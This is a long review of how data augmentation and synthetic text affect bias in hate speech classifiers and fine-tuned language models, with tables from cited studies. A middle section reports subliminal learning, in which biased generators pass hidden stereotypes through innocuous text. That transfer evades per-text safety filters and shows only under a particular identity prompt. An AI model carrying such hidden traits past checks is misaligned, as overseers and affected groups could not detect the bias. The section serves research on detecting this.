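An earlier version of the study, *A Target-Aware Analysis of Data Augmentation for Hate Speech Detection* (2024), covers four of the six models and includes some extra tests, such as mixtures of edited and generated posts.

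The table gives F1 for hateful posts. The Llama column is for Llama 3.1 with examples in its instructions, and the OPT-IML column is for a smaller model trained on the originals. Both models' instructions named a group.

| Group mentioned | 1,000 posts only | Same posts repeated | EDA | Llama 3.1 | OPT-IML |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.635 | 0.652 | 0.687 | 0.678 | 0.661 |
| Race | 0.696 | 0.740 | 0.771 | 0.767 | 0.720 |
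| National origin | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.582 | 0.578 | 0.516 |
| Sexuality | 0.756 | 0.787 | 0.806 | 0.801 | 0.789 |
| Religion | 0.485 | 0.571 | 0.601 | 0.589 | 0.493 |
| Disability | 0.698 | 0.732 | 0.799 | 0.774 | 0.735 |
| Age | 0.545 | 0.555 | 0.589 | 0.620 | 0.579 |
| Highest minus lowest | 0.271 | 0.232 | 0.224 | 0.223 | 0.296 |

EDA scored higher than all 24 versions with generated text for every group except age, though often by less than the scores varied between runs. It also narrowed the gap between groups. However, repeating the 1,000 posts until there were 31,000 of them achieved most of the same narrowing without changing a word. For religion, repetition accounts for about three quarters of EDA's improvement. (The repetition results are slightly odd, because every group's F1 rose while the overall F1 stayed at 0.65, so they may not be exact.)

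Generated text narrowed the gap in 19 of the 24 versions and widened it in the other five. With OPT-IML, overall F1 rose from 0.652 to 0.681, but the classifier improved much more on posts about sexuality, where it was already best, than on posts about religion, where it was worst.

These differences are hard to trace to what the generated posts said about each group. Casula and Tonelli's annotators found that only 36 to 72 percent of sampled posts matched the requested group, depending on the version. For example, a request for a hateful post about age produced an insult aimed at white men. Requesting equal numbers of posts about each group therefore doesn't produce equal numbers. Some of the posts improved the classifier even though they were nonsense. Annotators judged none of the sampled posts from one version of T5, another small model, to be realistic. A classifier trained with that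 version's posts averaged an F1 of 0.798 over the hateful and harmless classes, compared with 0.773 without them and 0.799 with EDA.

A higher score is thus poor evidence that synthetic text portrays groups accurately. In *Generation-Based Data Augmentation for Offensive Language Detection* (2023), an earlier study of four other datasets, Casula and Tonelli found that generated text did not reliably improve classifiers and had unpredictable effects on which words the classifiers associated with offence.

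### When the test changes, so does the winner

Casula and Tonelli also tested their classifiers on HateCheck, a set of short sentences that researchers wrote to expose weaknesses in hate speech classifiers. Many follow templates such as "I hate [group]", with an ordinary name for the group, whereas the training posts more often use slurs. The classifier trained on 1,000 of these posts did very badly, with F1 scores ranging from 0.10 on sentences about trans people to 0.25 on those about gay people. EDA raised the scores to between 0.40 (women) and 0.64 (Black people).

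Whether this made the classifier fairer depends on whether the groups' scores are compared by difference or by ratio. The difference between the best and worst groups grew from 0.15 to 0.24, but the worst group's score rose from 40 to 62 percent of the best group's, and Casula and Tonelli describe the scores as more even. Every group's score improved, so most people would probably prefer the classifier trained with EDA, but EDA would appear harmful in a study that reported only the difference.

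A classifier can also raise its F1 on hateful sentences by flagging more sentences of both kinds, hateful and harmless. About two thirds of HateCheck's sentences are hateful, so a classifier that flagged every sentence would score about 0.81, well above any of these. Some of EDA's improvement could come from flagging more sentences overall, including harmless ones that name the same groups.

Mixtures of edited and generated posts also did well, but the best mixture depended on the test. On ordinary posts, EDA combined with text from T5 had the highest F1 for hateful posts, 0.722, compared with 0.714 for EDA alone, but on HateCheck it scored lower than EDA alone for all seven groups. A mixture with text from OPT had the highest HateCheck scores for every group but scored lower than EDA alone on ordinary posts.

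### Posts generated in equal numbers for each group

*PersonaHate*, a much larger experiment, suggests that generated text can help neglected groups when researchers balance the data. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected text that eight language models generated about 34 groups and used a panel of models to label it. They kept roughly equal numbers of posts for each group, half of them hateful, so a group's name should be a poor clue to the label.

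The experiment used 12 groups on which a small language model performed badly. Without any training for the task, the model's F1 averaged 0.28 across these groups. Training it on about 2,000 posts about only the group being tested raised the average to 0.56, and training it on all 67,000 posts raised it to 0.80. The full set gave a higher F1 for every group, and the difference between the best and worst of the 12 fell from 0.30 to 0.21. For hate against men, the 2,000 posts about men raised F1 by less than 0.03, while the full set raised it by 0.46.

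Part of the advantage must come from having more than 30 times as many posts. In a separate comparison using one generator and 10,000 training posts per set, Zhang and colleagues found that covering all 34 groups instead of five raised the average F1 across four test datasets from 0.69 to 0.76. This supports covering more groups, but an overall score doesn't show whether F1 improved for each group.

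Another weakness of the group results is that language models wrote the test posts as well as the training posts. Detectors trained on the synthetic posts did better on that test than on the three written by people. One scored 0.89 on machine-written posts and 0.71 to 0.79 on human ones. The improvements for each group might therefore be smaller on real posts. The experiment also has no matching classifier trained on balanced human text, so it shows that balanced synthetic data can be useful but not that the generators were unbiased.

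### Poor paraphrases, better scores

Casula and colleagues, whose annotators had found many changed labels and missing groups in the paraphrases, also trained classifiers on paraphrases of the same kind, giving each one the label of its original post. The main results come from RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, trained on either about 30,000 original posts or one paraphrase of each. The ranges below cover paraphrases by Llama-2, Mistral and Mixtral. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless posts.

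| Training text | Posts from the same collection | Tweets on US politics and Covid | HateCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 0.811 | 0.507 | 0.386 |
| Paraphrases | 0.754–0.772 | 0.675–0.687 | 0.603–0.665 |
| Originals and paraphrases | 0.809–0.812 | 0.583–0.593 | 0.558–0.619 |
| Paraphrases that passed a label check | 0.802–0.808 | 0.525–0.539 | 0.346–0.371 |

Training a classifier on paraphrases alone lowered its score on posts like the originals but greatly raised its score on HateCheck. Training on the originals and paraphrases together kept most of the HateCheck improvement and barely lowered the score on posts like the originals. For the label check, a classifier trained on the originals removed paraphrases that no longer seemed to fit their labels. This reduced the share of paraphrases labelled hateful from 26 percent to between 2 and 4 percent, and the improvement on HateCheck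 disappeared.

The paraphrases with doubtful labels appear to have produced much of the gain. Casula and colleagues think they may have added variety, or stopped the classifier from relying on the particular slurs in the original posts. Another possibility is that polite paraphrases still labelled as hateful taught the classifier to associate words like "woman" and "homosexual" with hate. That would help it flag "I hate women", but it could also make it flag harmless remarks about women.

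Macro-F1 can't show which happened, even though it counts harmless sentences. Suppose a test has 700 hateful and 300 harmless sentences, roughly the balance in HateCheck. The rates here are invented.

| | Hateful sentences flagged | Harmless sentences flagged | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before augmentation | 20% | 10% | 0.40 |
| After augmentation | 75% | 40% | 0.665 |

The score rises by about as much as it did in the experiment, while harmless sentences are four times as likely to be flagged. The overall score would be the same whether most of the extra errors concerned one group or were spread evenly. Casula and colleagues published these scores for all groups together. Finding out whether their paraphrases made the classifiers less fair would require breaking down the errors on harmless sentences by group, which HateCheck makes possible because its sentences name their targets.

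### The missing test for race

Audits have found racial skew in translation systems, most clearly in how they handle names, and other researchers have found it in classifiers. No study appears to have traced the skew from a translation system, through the augmented text, to a classifier that produces more false positives for one group than another.

Three studies report bias in classifiers, but they concern human-written training data or finished tools, not the effect of augmentation. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) found that classifiers trained on five collections of tweets all assigned tweets in African American English to classes such as hate speech or harassment more often than tweets in standard English. The difference was usually smaller among tweets that shared a telling keyword, but it remained. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting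 Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, attribute the high false-positive rate for the dialect to skewed labels and to the tendency of classifiers to amplify them. Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, tested widely used tools on tweets, YouTube data and interviews, and found that most were still biased.

Two experiments that did alter text come closer to testing this. Chi and colleagues used back-translation, EDA and masked-word replacement in a training method designed to make classifiers fairer by encouraging them to represent texts with the same label in similar ways, whichever group the texts concern. One of their datasets contains comments that mention race. On the other, a set of biographies, the method narrowed the gap between men and women whichever kind of altered text it used. However, they didn't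 measure how the translation system had changed each group's texts, and because the method itself narrows the gap, it could hide any harm from the translations.

The other experiment, reported in *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026), replaced clinical notes with versions rephrased by language models. Classifiers trained on the rephrased notes showed no significant change in fairness between white and nonwhite patients, between men and women, or between patients over and under 50. This is the best evidence here that rewriting can leave racial gaps unchanged. The result probably doesn't carry over to toxicity, because medical staff write the notes, so a patient's dialect seldom affects the wording, and phrasing a diagnosis more politely doesn't change the diagnosis.

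An experiment on toxicity would need tweets in both African American English and standard English, labelled by people who know the dialect. The usual collections are a poor starting point. *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework* (2021) reports that in one collection, 98 percent of tweets in African American English and 80 percent of those in standard English were labelled toxic, and in another, 84 and 26 percent. That leaves only about 100 harmless tweets in the dialect in one collection and 200 in the other. A study could need about 1,800 to have a good chance of detecting a rise in the false-positive rate from 10 to 13 percent, though fewer would do if every classifier were tested on the same tweets.

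The researchers would back-translate the training tweets and count how often the dialect remained in harmless tweets and in offensive ones. They would do the same for identity terms to see whether the translation system dropped them unevenly.

They would then train the same classifier several times on each of four datasets: the originals alone, the originals repeated, the originals with random word edits, and the originals with back-translated copies. The last three should be equal in size and have the same share of offensive tweets. They would test the classifiers on harmless, untranslated tweets and compare false-positive rates between the dialects. They should also set each classifier's threshold so that all flag the same share of tweets overall. Otherwise, a classifier that had only become more likely to flag any tweet could appear to have learned a new bias against one group.

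A wider gap with back-translation than with repetition or random edits would suggest that the translation system was responsible, but the researchers could test the cause directly with one more dataset. They could remove some of the back-translated copies until the dialect survived equally often in harmless and offensive tweets, while keeping the dataset's size and share of offensive tweets the same. If the extra false positives disappeared, the uneven loss of dialect would be the likely cause. If they remained, the cause would be something else in the translations, such as softened insults still labeled "offensive".

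## Experiments with language models fine-tuned on generated text

Most of the classifiers described so far were small models that only sort texts. A large language model can do the same job after fine-tuning, which means training an existing model a little further on examples of the task. Developers who have too few examples sometimes use the same model to write more. The generator and the classifier then start as the same model, with the same biases.

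Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, ran the broadest experiment on fine-tuning language models on generated text. They define bias inheritance as the propagation and amplification of biases when someone fine-tunes a language model on data that may be biased. Their main variable, γ, is the share of training texts that are generated. They call it the "bias ratio", but it doesn't measure how biased the generated texts are, so a training set with a ratio of 20 percent could contain a lot of bias or very little.

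### Six ways to ask for a biography

Li and colleagues mainly used Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, with synthetic text making up 0, 5, 10, 20 or 50 percent of the training data. For gender, the training set was 3,600 short biographies, each labelled with one of six professions. The real biographies came from the web, with equal numbers of men and women in each profession. The total stayed at 3,600, so only 1,800 biographies were real when the synthetic share was 50 percent.

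Llama generated the other biographies from six types of prompt. Each prompt either describes one person (contextual) or makes the model choose between two (contrastive). Each also either states one characteristic (explicit, single), states several (explicit, intersectional), or gives only a name (implicit).

| Type of prompt | Example of what Llama had to write |
|---|---|
| Contextual, single, explicit | A biography of a female professor |
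| Contextual, intersectional, explicit | A biography of a 40-year-old male professor influenced by Portuguese culture |
| Contextual, implicit | A biography of someone called João |
| Contrastive, single, explicit | A man and a woman are professors at the same university: a biography of the outstanding one |
| Contrastive, intersectional, explicit | The same choice, with each person's age and culture added |
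| Contrastive, implicit | The same choice between two people known only by name |

None of these prompts contains a request for a stereotype. A seventh type, which Li and colleagues call neutral, contains only a request for a biography of, for example, a professor or a nurse.

The culture experiments used 2,833 examples based on international opinion surveys and covered Arabic, Chinese, Portuguese and Spanish cultures. In the synthetic part, Llama either answered the survey questions in a role, such as a person influenced by Spanish culture, or judged which of two people would agree more with a statement.

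Li and colleagues then tested the fine-tuned models on ten tasks. Three concerned gender: identifying a person's profession from a biography, recommending a salary and choosing whom to hire. The other seven concerned culture. Six of these tested detection of offensive language, hate speech, spam, vulgarity, bias and abuse. In the seventh, the model wrote stories about people with names from each culture.

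### Accuracy, salaries and hiring

Adding generated biographies raised accuracy on men's biographies and lowered it on women's, whatever the prompt type or synthetic share. This narrowed the gap between the two groups, since Li and colleagues' charts put accuracy at about 84 to 87 percent for women and 80 to 83 percent for men. Li and colleagues nevertheless describe the result as a widening gap between a majority and a minority group. Judged by the gap alone, the model would seem fairer, even though it had become worse at recognising women's professions. The changes were small, since one percentage point is nine of the 900 women in the test set, but they were statistically significant in Li and colleagues' t-tests.

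The model read biographies of job applicants and recommended an annual salary for each. The average was already higher for men than for women. Fine-tuning on synthetic text raised both averages, but it raised men's more with every type of prompt except the contrastive implicit one. Part of the original gap may be legitimate, because the men and women in the test were different people with different careers, but this wouldn't explain why the gap grew.

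In the hiring test, the model was told that the candidates had similar qualifications and chose from eight names, a man's and a woman's from each culture. Training on generated biographies made it choose Spanish names more often, especially men's, and Arabic names less often. The neutral prompt produced the largest disparities, although it mentions neither gender nor culture. The effect of the synthetic share is less clear. The published paper reports that the advantage of Spanish men over Spanish women grew most at synthetic shares of 5 and 10 percent, but an earlier version, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), *Understanding and Mitigating the Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation*, gives 20 and 50 percent.

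Across the gender tasks, the contrastive explicit and contextual implicit prompts did the most harm. Li and colleagues suggest that contrastive prompts directly reinforce differences between groups because the model has to choose between them. A name may have a subtler effect by suggesting both a gender and a culture.

### Detecting abuse

Li and colleagues divided the detection tasks into ones directly related to bias, such as spotting homophobia and misogyny, and ones only indirectly related, such as spotting spam. Fine-tuning on data that was 10 or 20 percent synthetic generally improved performance on the indirectly related tasks. Performance on the directly related tasks fell even at low synthetic shares and kept falling as the share rose. Li and colleagues think the extra text helped the model generalise but also taught it stereotypes that made attacks on particular groups harder to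 recognise.

The division between directly and indirectly related tasks is rough. The indirect category includes one test on tweets that other researchers had collected to study misogyny and another on hate speech against immigrants and women, while the direct category includes general insults. For Chinese, the only indirectly related test was spam detection, so the improvement was in detecting spam in text messages and reviews, not abuse. For Arabic, the only directly related test covered bias in posts about the war in Gaza.

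The models were also poor detectors to begin with. Their macro-F1 scores ranged from about 40 to 56 out of 100, while random guessing on a two-class task would score about 50. Most of the changes were no more than a few points. The pattern is more convincing because it appeared in all four cultures, but a classifier scoring 80 or 90 might not lose the same amount.

In the stories, the share of negative adjectives fell for characters with Spanish names. For characters with Arabic names, it rose noticeably when 20 or 50 percent of the fine-tuning text was synthetic. The same kind of synthetic text can therefore improve one group's portrayal and worsen another's.

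### Five rounds

Li and colleagues also repeated the gender experiment for five rounds, each time mixing equal parts of freshly sampled real biographies and synthetic ones from the neutral prompt. Accuracy now fell for men as well as women. Recommended salaries rose for men and fell for women, and the model chose Arabic candidates less and less often. Li and colleagues conclude that the bias accumulates and eventually hurts the majority too.

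Average salaries changed modestly, staying between roughly $121,000 and $125,000 for men and between $102,000 and $104,000 for women. To tell how much of the decline in accuracy came from the synthetic text, we would need a matching five-round experiment with only real biographies. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* includes such a comparison and reports that the gender gap generally grew with synthetic text but not with human text. In *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data*, Kattamuri, Vats and colleagues (2025) instead found that bias moved towards the generator's own level, whether it started above or below that level.

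### A model that moved the other way

Li and colleagues got different results with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. They started with 89,600 real biographies, about 25 times as many as for Llama, and replaced half of them with synthetic ones. Recommended salaries fell for men and rose for women. The model also chose men less often and women more often, whichever type of prompt had produced the text.

These shifts favoured women in both tasks. They narrowed the salary gap, since men had higher recommended salaries than women, but widened the gap in hiring. The charts show that women already received roughly three quarters of the hiring recommendations before any synthetic text was used.

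Li and colleagues suggest that alignment training, in which developers teach a model to reflect values such as fairness, had made GPT-4o-mini favour underrepresented groups, and that fine-tuning on its own text reinforced this preference. This is plausible, but the version of Llama they used had also undergone alignment training. Their tests of other models are also inconclusive. Four sizes of Qwen3, a Chinese model, behaved like Llama, raising men's salaries more than women's and choosing women less often. The salary gap generally grew with model size. A 7-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek, built on an earlier Qwen model, shifted in women's favour.

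Llama's salaries and GPT-4o-mini's hiring drifted further towards the group already favoured, but in GPT-4o-mini's salaries, men started ahead and lost ground. A developer would therefore have trouble predicting the direction of the change from the model's existing bias, and would need to measure each task separately.

### More women in the text, lower accuracy on women

Accuracy on women fell even though the fine-tuned model had more biographies of women than of men to learn from. The real biographies were evenly split, and Llama, given the neutral prompt, wrote more biographies of women than of men for every profession except architect, including software engineer and professor.

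An invented example shows how this could still do harm. A training set has 600 nurses and 600 professors, half of them women. Someone replaces half of each profession with synthetic biographies, and the generator makes 95 percent of its nurses and 60 percent of its professors women. The new training set looks like this:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 435 | 165 |
| Professors | 330 | 270 |

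There are now 330 female professors instead of 300. But 57 percent of the women are now nurses, so a woman with an ambiguous biography is more likely to be put in the more female profession, as in the earlier example of engineers and teachers. The counts of women and of female professors in the synthetic text would both look reassuring, so we have to compare the professions to see the problem.

The skew can't fully explain the Llama results, because it would also make male nurses harder to recognise, and accuracy on men rose. Accuracy on women also fell when the prompts specified gender, which suggests that what the biographies said about men and women mattered as well as how many there were of each. Equal numbers of men and women in synthetic text don't guarantee that a model trained on it will treat them equally.

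### Three conjectures about the cause

Li and colleagues offer three explanations as conjecture: the synthetic text doesn't match real people's values, it represents groups unevenly, and its overall distribution differs from that of real text.

The evidence on values comes from the survey questions, which Llama answered in the role of someone from each culture. Its answers often differed from those of real respondents, more so for Arabic and Chinese culture than for Portuguese and Spanish. Training on wrong answers about a culture could plausibly distort how a model judges text from that culture. But detection of bias and abuse worsened for all four cultures, including Portuguese and Spanish, which Llama represented better, and the explanation does not obviously apply to biographies.

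The gender counts support the second explanation only weakly. They confirm that Llama represents groups unevenly, but women are the more numerous group, so Li and colleagues would need to explain how the imbalance lowered accuracy on women.

For the third, they compared Llama's internal representations of real and synthetic texts. The two formed clearly different clusters in most cases. This is plausible. One real biography in the training data, labeled "architect", describes a marine engineer who spent ten years on container ships and gas carriers. A model asked for an architect's biography would be unlikely to write that. If synthetic biographies are too typical, a model trained on them may learn too little about unusual careers.

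The difference between real and synthetic text doesn't have to involve bias, though. Contrastive prompts produced text far from the originals and did some of the worst damage, which fits the theory, but on the cultural questions they also changed the question itself. Li and colleagues had no synthetic text known to be free of bias to compare with theirs. Without it, they can't separate the effect of biased text from the effect of any synthetic text, or from the effect of having fewer real examples. (They also based three remedies on the explanations, with mixed results.)

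### Preferences hidden in numbers

In Li and colleagues' experiments, a reader could look for the bias in the biographies, but Cloud and colleagues (2025) described a case where the generated text contained no bias a reader could find. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) explains the set-up. A language model with a strong preference, such as an obsession with cats, wrote sequences of numbers. The researchers discarded any sequence that contained anything else and fine-tuned a second model on the rest. The second model sometimes chose cats too when asked for its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning.

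*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises the finding that a model could pick up the trait from unrelated data only if both models were adapted from the same trained model, called the base model. The theory is that when two models start with the same internal settings, adjusting one to imitate the other's numbers also tends to make it more like the other in general.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) later found some transfer even between models that differed in their starting settings, training data, size or design. With sampled text, which augmentation normally uses, this transfer was usually much weaker. In one family of small models, when both models had the same base, the preference ended up stronger than in any control run in 97 percent of runs, with a median increase of 35.3 percentage points among those runs. When the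 models had different starting settings and had seen their training data in a different order, this happened in 19 percent of runs, with a median increase of 0.8 points among them. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) adds that transfer between different models is possible when the generated texts cover a broad range of subjects, as a realistic training set might.

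Tang and colleagues also tested which features of the number sequences carried the preference for cats, since a person could read thousands of them without learning anything about cats. They made new sequences by drawing each number at random, keeping only how often the biased model used each number. In the small models, these random sequences still transferred 40 to 92 percent of the preference. In a larger family, they transferred only 5 to 36 percent, so there the order of the numbers or their relation to the prompt must have mattered more.

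Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it depended heavily on the training settings and disappeared when they retrained the whole model instead of a small add-on, and they did not find it in Llama 3.1. Tang and colleagues did find it after retraining a whole model, though a much smaller one. Most of these experiments also concern animals. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* points out that studies of this kind can't tell whether a model comes to like owls or just tends to bring them up, and this difference would matter a great deal if the subject were a religion.

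### Stereotypes hidden in harmless text

Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, tested the idea on social bias. They made generators biased, had them write stories and code, and removed every text that mentioned the stereotyped group. They then fine-tuned other copies of the models on the remaining texts. The four main stereotypes were that Muslims are dangerous, that poor people are lazy, that Black people are more athletic than intelligent, and that men are natural leaders.

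The test used questions such as who probably planted a bomb, without enough information to answer, so the right response was that nobody can tell. The bias score is in effect the percentage of answers that follow the stereotype minus the percentage that go against it. Training on the harmless-looking stories raised this score by an average of 25 points for Llama 3.1, 20 for Mistral and 16 for OLMo, three models of similar size. Code raised it less, by 16, 3 and 6 points respectively. Each of these averages uses the highest score reached during training, which makes the effect look somewhat larger than at a fixed stopping point. Solutions to mathematics problems had almost no effect, presumably because they leave little room for variation in style.

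The bias also appeared when the models wrote freely. The share of Llama's answers that another model judged biased rose from about 20 percent to between 47 and 80 percent, depending on the stereotype. Attempts to instil the opposite beliefs, such as that poor people are diligent, produced shifts of only 2 to 5 points. Cho and colleagues argue that the training injects a new bias rather than just bringing out an old one, but the smaller shifts for opposite beliefs suggest that hidden signals work best when they strengthen an association the model already has.

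Text from an unaltered generator lowered the bias scores or left them almost unchanged, which is the most reassuring result for ordinary augmentation. Text from a biased generator also had a much weaker effect on models from a different family. Mistral's average score rose by 19 points after training on text from a biased Mistral model but by 7 after training on text from a biased Llama model. OLMo's rose by 14 points with text from a biased OLMo model but fell by 3 with text from the biased Llama model. Small classifiers such as BERT share no base model with the chatbots that might paraphrase their training data, so they probably pick up less bias this way, though Cho and colleagues didn't test any. The risk is greater for someone who fine-tunes a language model on text of unknown origin.

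### The limits of reading the text

Readers can find many of the problems described earlier, such as a paraphrase that no longer mentions gay people or a hateful post that has become polite, but they are unlikely to notice a bias that exists only in the frequencies of ordinary words. Suppose a biased generator uses some harmless word in 11 percent of its texts and an unbiased one uses it in 10 percent. A person who reads 500 texts from each would expect to find the word in about 55 and 50 of them, a difference that could well be chance. In 20,000 texts from each, the counts would be about 2,200 and 2,000, and a computer could easily detect the difference.

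Automatic filters that judge one text at a time have the same weakness. Cho and colleagues ran two safety models over about 30,000 of their biased texts. The models flagged several hundred for other reasons, such as violence in horror stories, but flagged no text for the stereotype it contained.

Tests on whole datasets do better. Cho and colleagues' statistical test flagged 15 of 24 biased datasets and none of 12 clean ones. However, it has to start from a suspected stereotype, and it caught only one of the six datasets that carried the stereotype about men as leaders. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (Jürß and Liò, 2026) tests a method for finding the subject of a hidden bias without knowing it in advance. The method compares the average meaning of a dataset's texts with that of clean answers to the same prompts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect,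 it scored 0.83 when the researchers had a clean version of the generator and 0.46 when they didn't know which model had written the text. It often found only the general subject, such as religion instead of Catholicism, and it couldn't tell whether the bias was for or against the subject.

Jürß and Liò cite work by Gisler, He and Qiu in which a model's preference also survived in faithful paraphrases, and passed to another model even through text that openly contradicted it. An annotator who checks that each paraphrase keeps the meaning, the label and the group could therefore approve every paraphrase in a dataset that still carries the generator's preference.

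Tests of the trained model can also miss the bias it picked up from the generator. Nief and colleagues trained a model on numbers generated by another model that was biased towards wolves. Each training example began with a short introduction that identified the model being trained as ChatGPT. When tested with the same introduction, the trained model mentioned wolves in up to 98 percent of its answers about favourite animals. With an introduction that identified it as Qwen, it mentioned them in about 1 percent.

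## Experiments over several generations of synthetic text

A model that picks up a bias from synthetic text can pass it on if it generates the next batch. In some experiments the bias grew for several rounds, while in others it levelled off early or, occasionally, shrank. Only some of these results match the usual expectation, given in the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), that each round compounds the bias. Much of the variation between experiments comes from how the researchers set up the rounds.

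### How the rounds work

In a typical experiment, a model learns from human text and then writes a batch of synthetic text. Training on that batch produces the next model, which writes the next batch. Some researchers start from a fresh copy of the original model each time, so only the text can carry a bias forward. Others keep training the same model, so changes to its internal settings build up as well. Researchers can also skip the training and feed a model's output back to it as a prompt. Repeated back-translation through one translation system works this way, as did the earlier calculation in which copies of copies lost a group's name.

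The results also depend on how much human text the training data includes. The harshest designs discard human text after the first round, while milder ones mix some back in or keep every earlier batch alongside the new one. Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023) found in *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* that how quickly the output loses variety depends on the mix of real and generated text. Human text can also enter through the prompts, for example when the model finishes a biography that a person began.

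### Model collapse and vanishing groups

Repeated training on synthetic text can lead to model collapse, in which the rarer parts of the original data disappear and the output converges on a few common types. Chance alone can start this. Suppose 2 of 1,000 biographies describe male midwives, and an unbiased model writes 1,000 new ones in the same proportions. The new batch has a 14 percent chance of containing no male midwives, and a model trained only on that batch could never bring them back. If each model trains only on the previous model's output, the chance that male midwives have disappeared rises to 54 percent after five rounds and 71 percent after ten. Keeping the original 1,000 biographies in the training set prevents the loss.

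Chance affects large groups much less. If 30 percent of the biographies describe women, chance would typically move that share by about 5 points in either direction over ten rounds. A bigger or steadier drift suggests that the generator favours one group.

Such a preference can come from temperature, an ordinary setting that controls how strongly a model favours likely words when it samples. At a temperature of 1, the model follows the probabilities it has learned. At 0.9, a 70/30 split between "he" and "she" becomes 72/28. This small shift compounds if each new model learns the previous model's split exactly and samples in the same way, reaching 81/19 after five rounds. At 0.7, the split would be 77/23 after one round and more than 99/1 after five.

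Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, showed that a chain of models can erase a group, although they worked with images rather than text. They trained each image generator on the output of the previous one, and each classifier on labels from the previous classifier. In one dataset of celebrity photographs, labelled by whether the person was attractive, the smaller gender group vanished from the generated faces within ten generations.

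Collapse didn't always remove the smaller group. With handwritten digits coloured to stand for two groups, the images converged on something like an 8, but the balance between the groups barely changed. With another set of face photographs, the images deteriorated while the balance held. Wyllie and colleagues conclude that it is hard to predict what will survive. They also report that checks on such a system can mislead, because classifiers looked almost perfectly accurate and fair when judged by the previous classifier's labels, even as they got worse by the original ones.

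The experiment is weak evidence about how often this would happen to text. All the synthetic data came from the immediately preceding models, which Wyllie and colleagues call a worst case. Mixing in an equal amount of real data greatly slowed the decline. Their first generator also learned only from the experiment's dataset, whereas a language model has already been trained on a vast amount of human writing. Text augmentation also usually copies labels that people chose, so it doesn't pass a classifier's mistakes to later generations.

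### Five rounds of biographies

In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin tested fairness in text directly, using Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with only half a billion parameters, and 27,752 human biographies split equally among 28 professions. They did not balance men and women within each profession, and about nine in ten nurses in the test data were women.

After training on the human biographies, the model generated new ones in one of two ways. In seeded generation, it was given the first 30 tokens (words or parts of words) of a real biography and completed it, so humans had written nearly half of the average synthetic biography. In few-shot generation, it was given three real biographies and generated another for a given profession. The researchers then either kept training the same model, which they call recursive training, or returned to the starting model each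 time. As a control, they trained another model repeatedly on the human biographies.

In the fairness test, the model chose between a person's real profession and one alternative, for example between nurse and physician. Proskurina and colleagues subtracted the model's accuracy for women from its accuracy for men in each of 28 professions, squared the differences, averaged the squares and took the square root. The result, in percentage points, is zero only if the model is equally accurate for men and women in every profession, and squaring gives larger differences more weight.

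| Round | Human text only | Same model, seeded | Same model, few-shot | Fresh copy, seeded | Fresh copy, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| 1 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 17.5 | 16.4 |
| 2 | 11.3 | 15.4 | 18.8 | 17.4 | 16.4 |
| 3 | 12.4 | 15.9 | 15.6 | 14.2 | 18.2 |
| 4 | 12.6 | 20.4 | 13.9 | 18.3 | 19.7 |
| 5 | | 19.4 | 13.5 | 17.9 | 18.9 |

All 20 results with synthetic text are above the starting level, and all four later results with human text are below it. This is good evidence that the synthetic text widened the gap. The change from one round to the next is less reliable, because the results have no error bars and the gaps for some professions changed sharply. In one run, the gap for fashion models went from 46 points in men's favour to 12 points in women's favour in a single round.

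When the same model kept training on seeded biographies, the gender gap rose from 13.18 to 19.38. The model increasingly sorted people into the job stereotypically associated with their gender. Attorneys and nurses account for about two-thirds of the increase in the squared differences. For attorneys, where the alternative was "paralegal", the model's accuracy for women went from 20.5 points below its accuracy for men to 49 points below. For nurses, where the alternative was "physician", its accuracy for men went from 9 points below its accuracy for women to 43 points below.

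The way the model wrote the biographies may explain this. In the published example of seeded generation, the prompt doesn't name the profession. If an opening said only that a woman worked at a law firm, the model could complete it as a paralegal's biography, and the next round of training would use that biography. Nobody has checked the synthetic biographies for this pattern.

### Whether fairness fails before quality

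Proskurina and colleagues argue that fairness deteriorates before the usual signs of model collapse appear, so a decline in fairness could serve as an early warning. Their main evidence is that the gap grew while perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, improved. In the recursive seeded run, perplexity fell from 16.07 to 10.55.

However, Proskurina and colleagues calculated perplexity on each round's own training text. This can be misleading, because a model predicts its own writing easily and gets better at predicting any text it trains on repeatedly. In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 for ten rounds on news articles it had written, and perplexity fell steadily even as the articles became repetitive. To show that quality held up, Proskurina and colleagues would have needed to measure perplexity on the same unseen biographies written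 by people in every round.

They also tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering subjects such as law and medicine. Scores in the same run fell from 42 to 32 percent. Guessing would score 25 percent, so it is hard to call the scores stable. But the control suggests that synthetic text caused little of the drop. The table compares the two models after the same number of rounds, including the first round, which used human text.

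| After five rounds in all | Human text only | Same model, seeded |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on training text | 12.0 | 11.5 |
| MMLU score | 34.6% | 33.8% |
| Accuracy on professions | 74.3% | 81.9% |
| Fairness gap | 12.6 | 20.4 |

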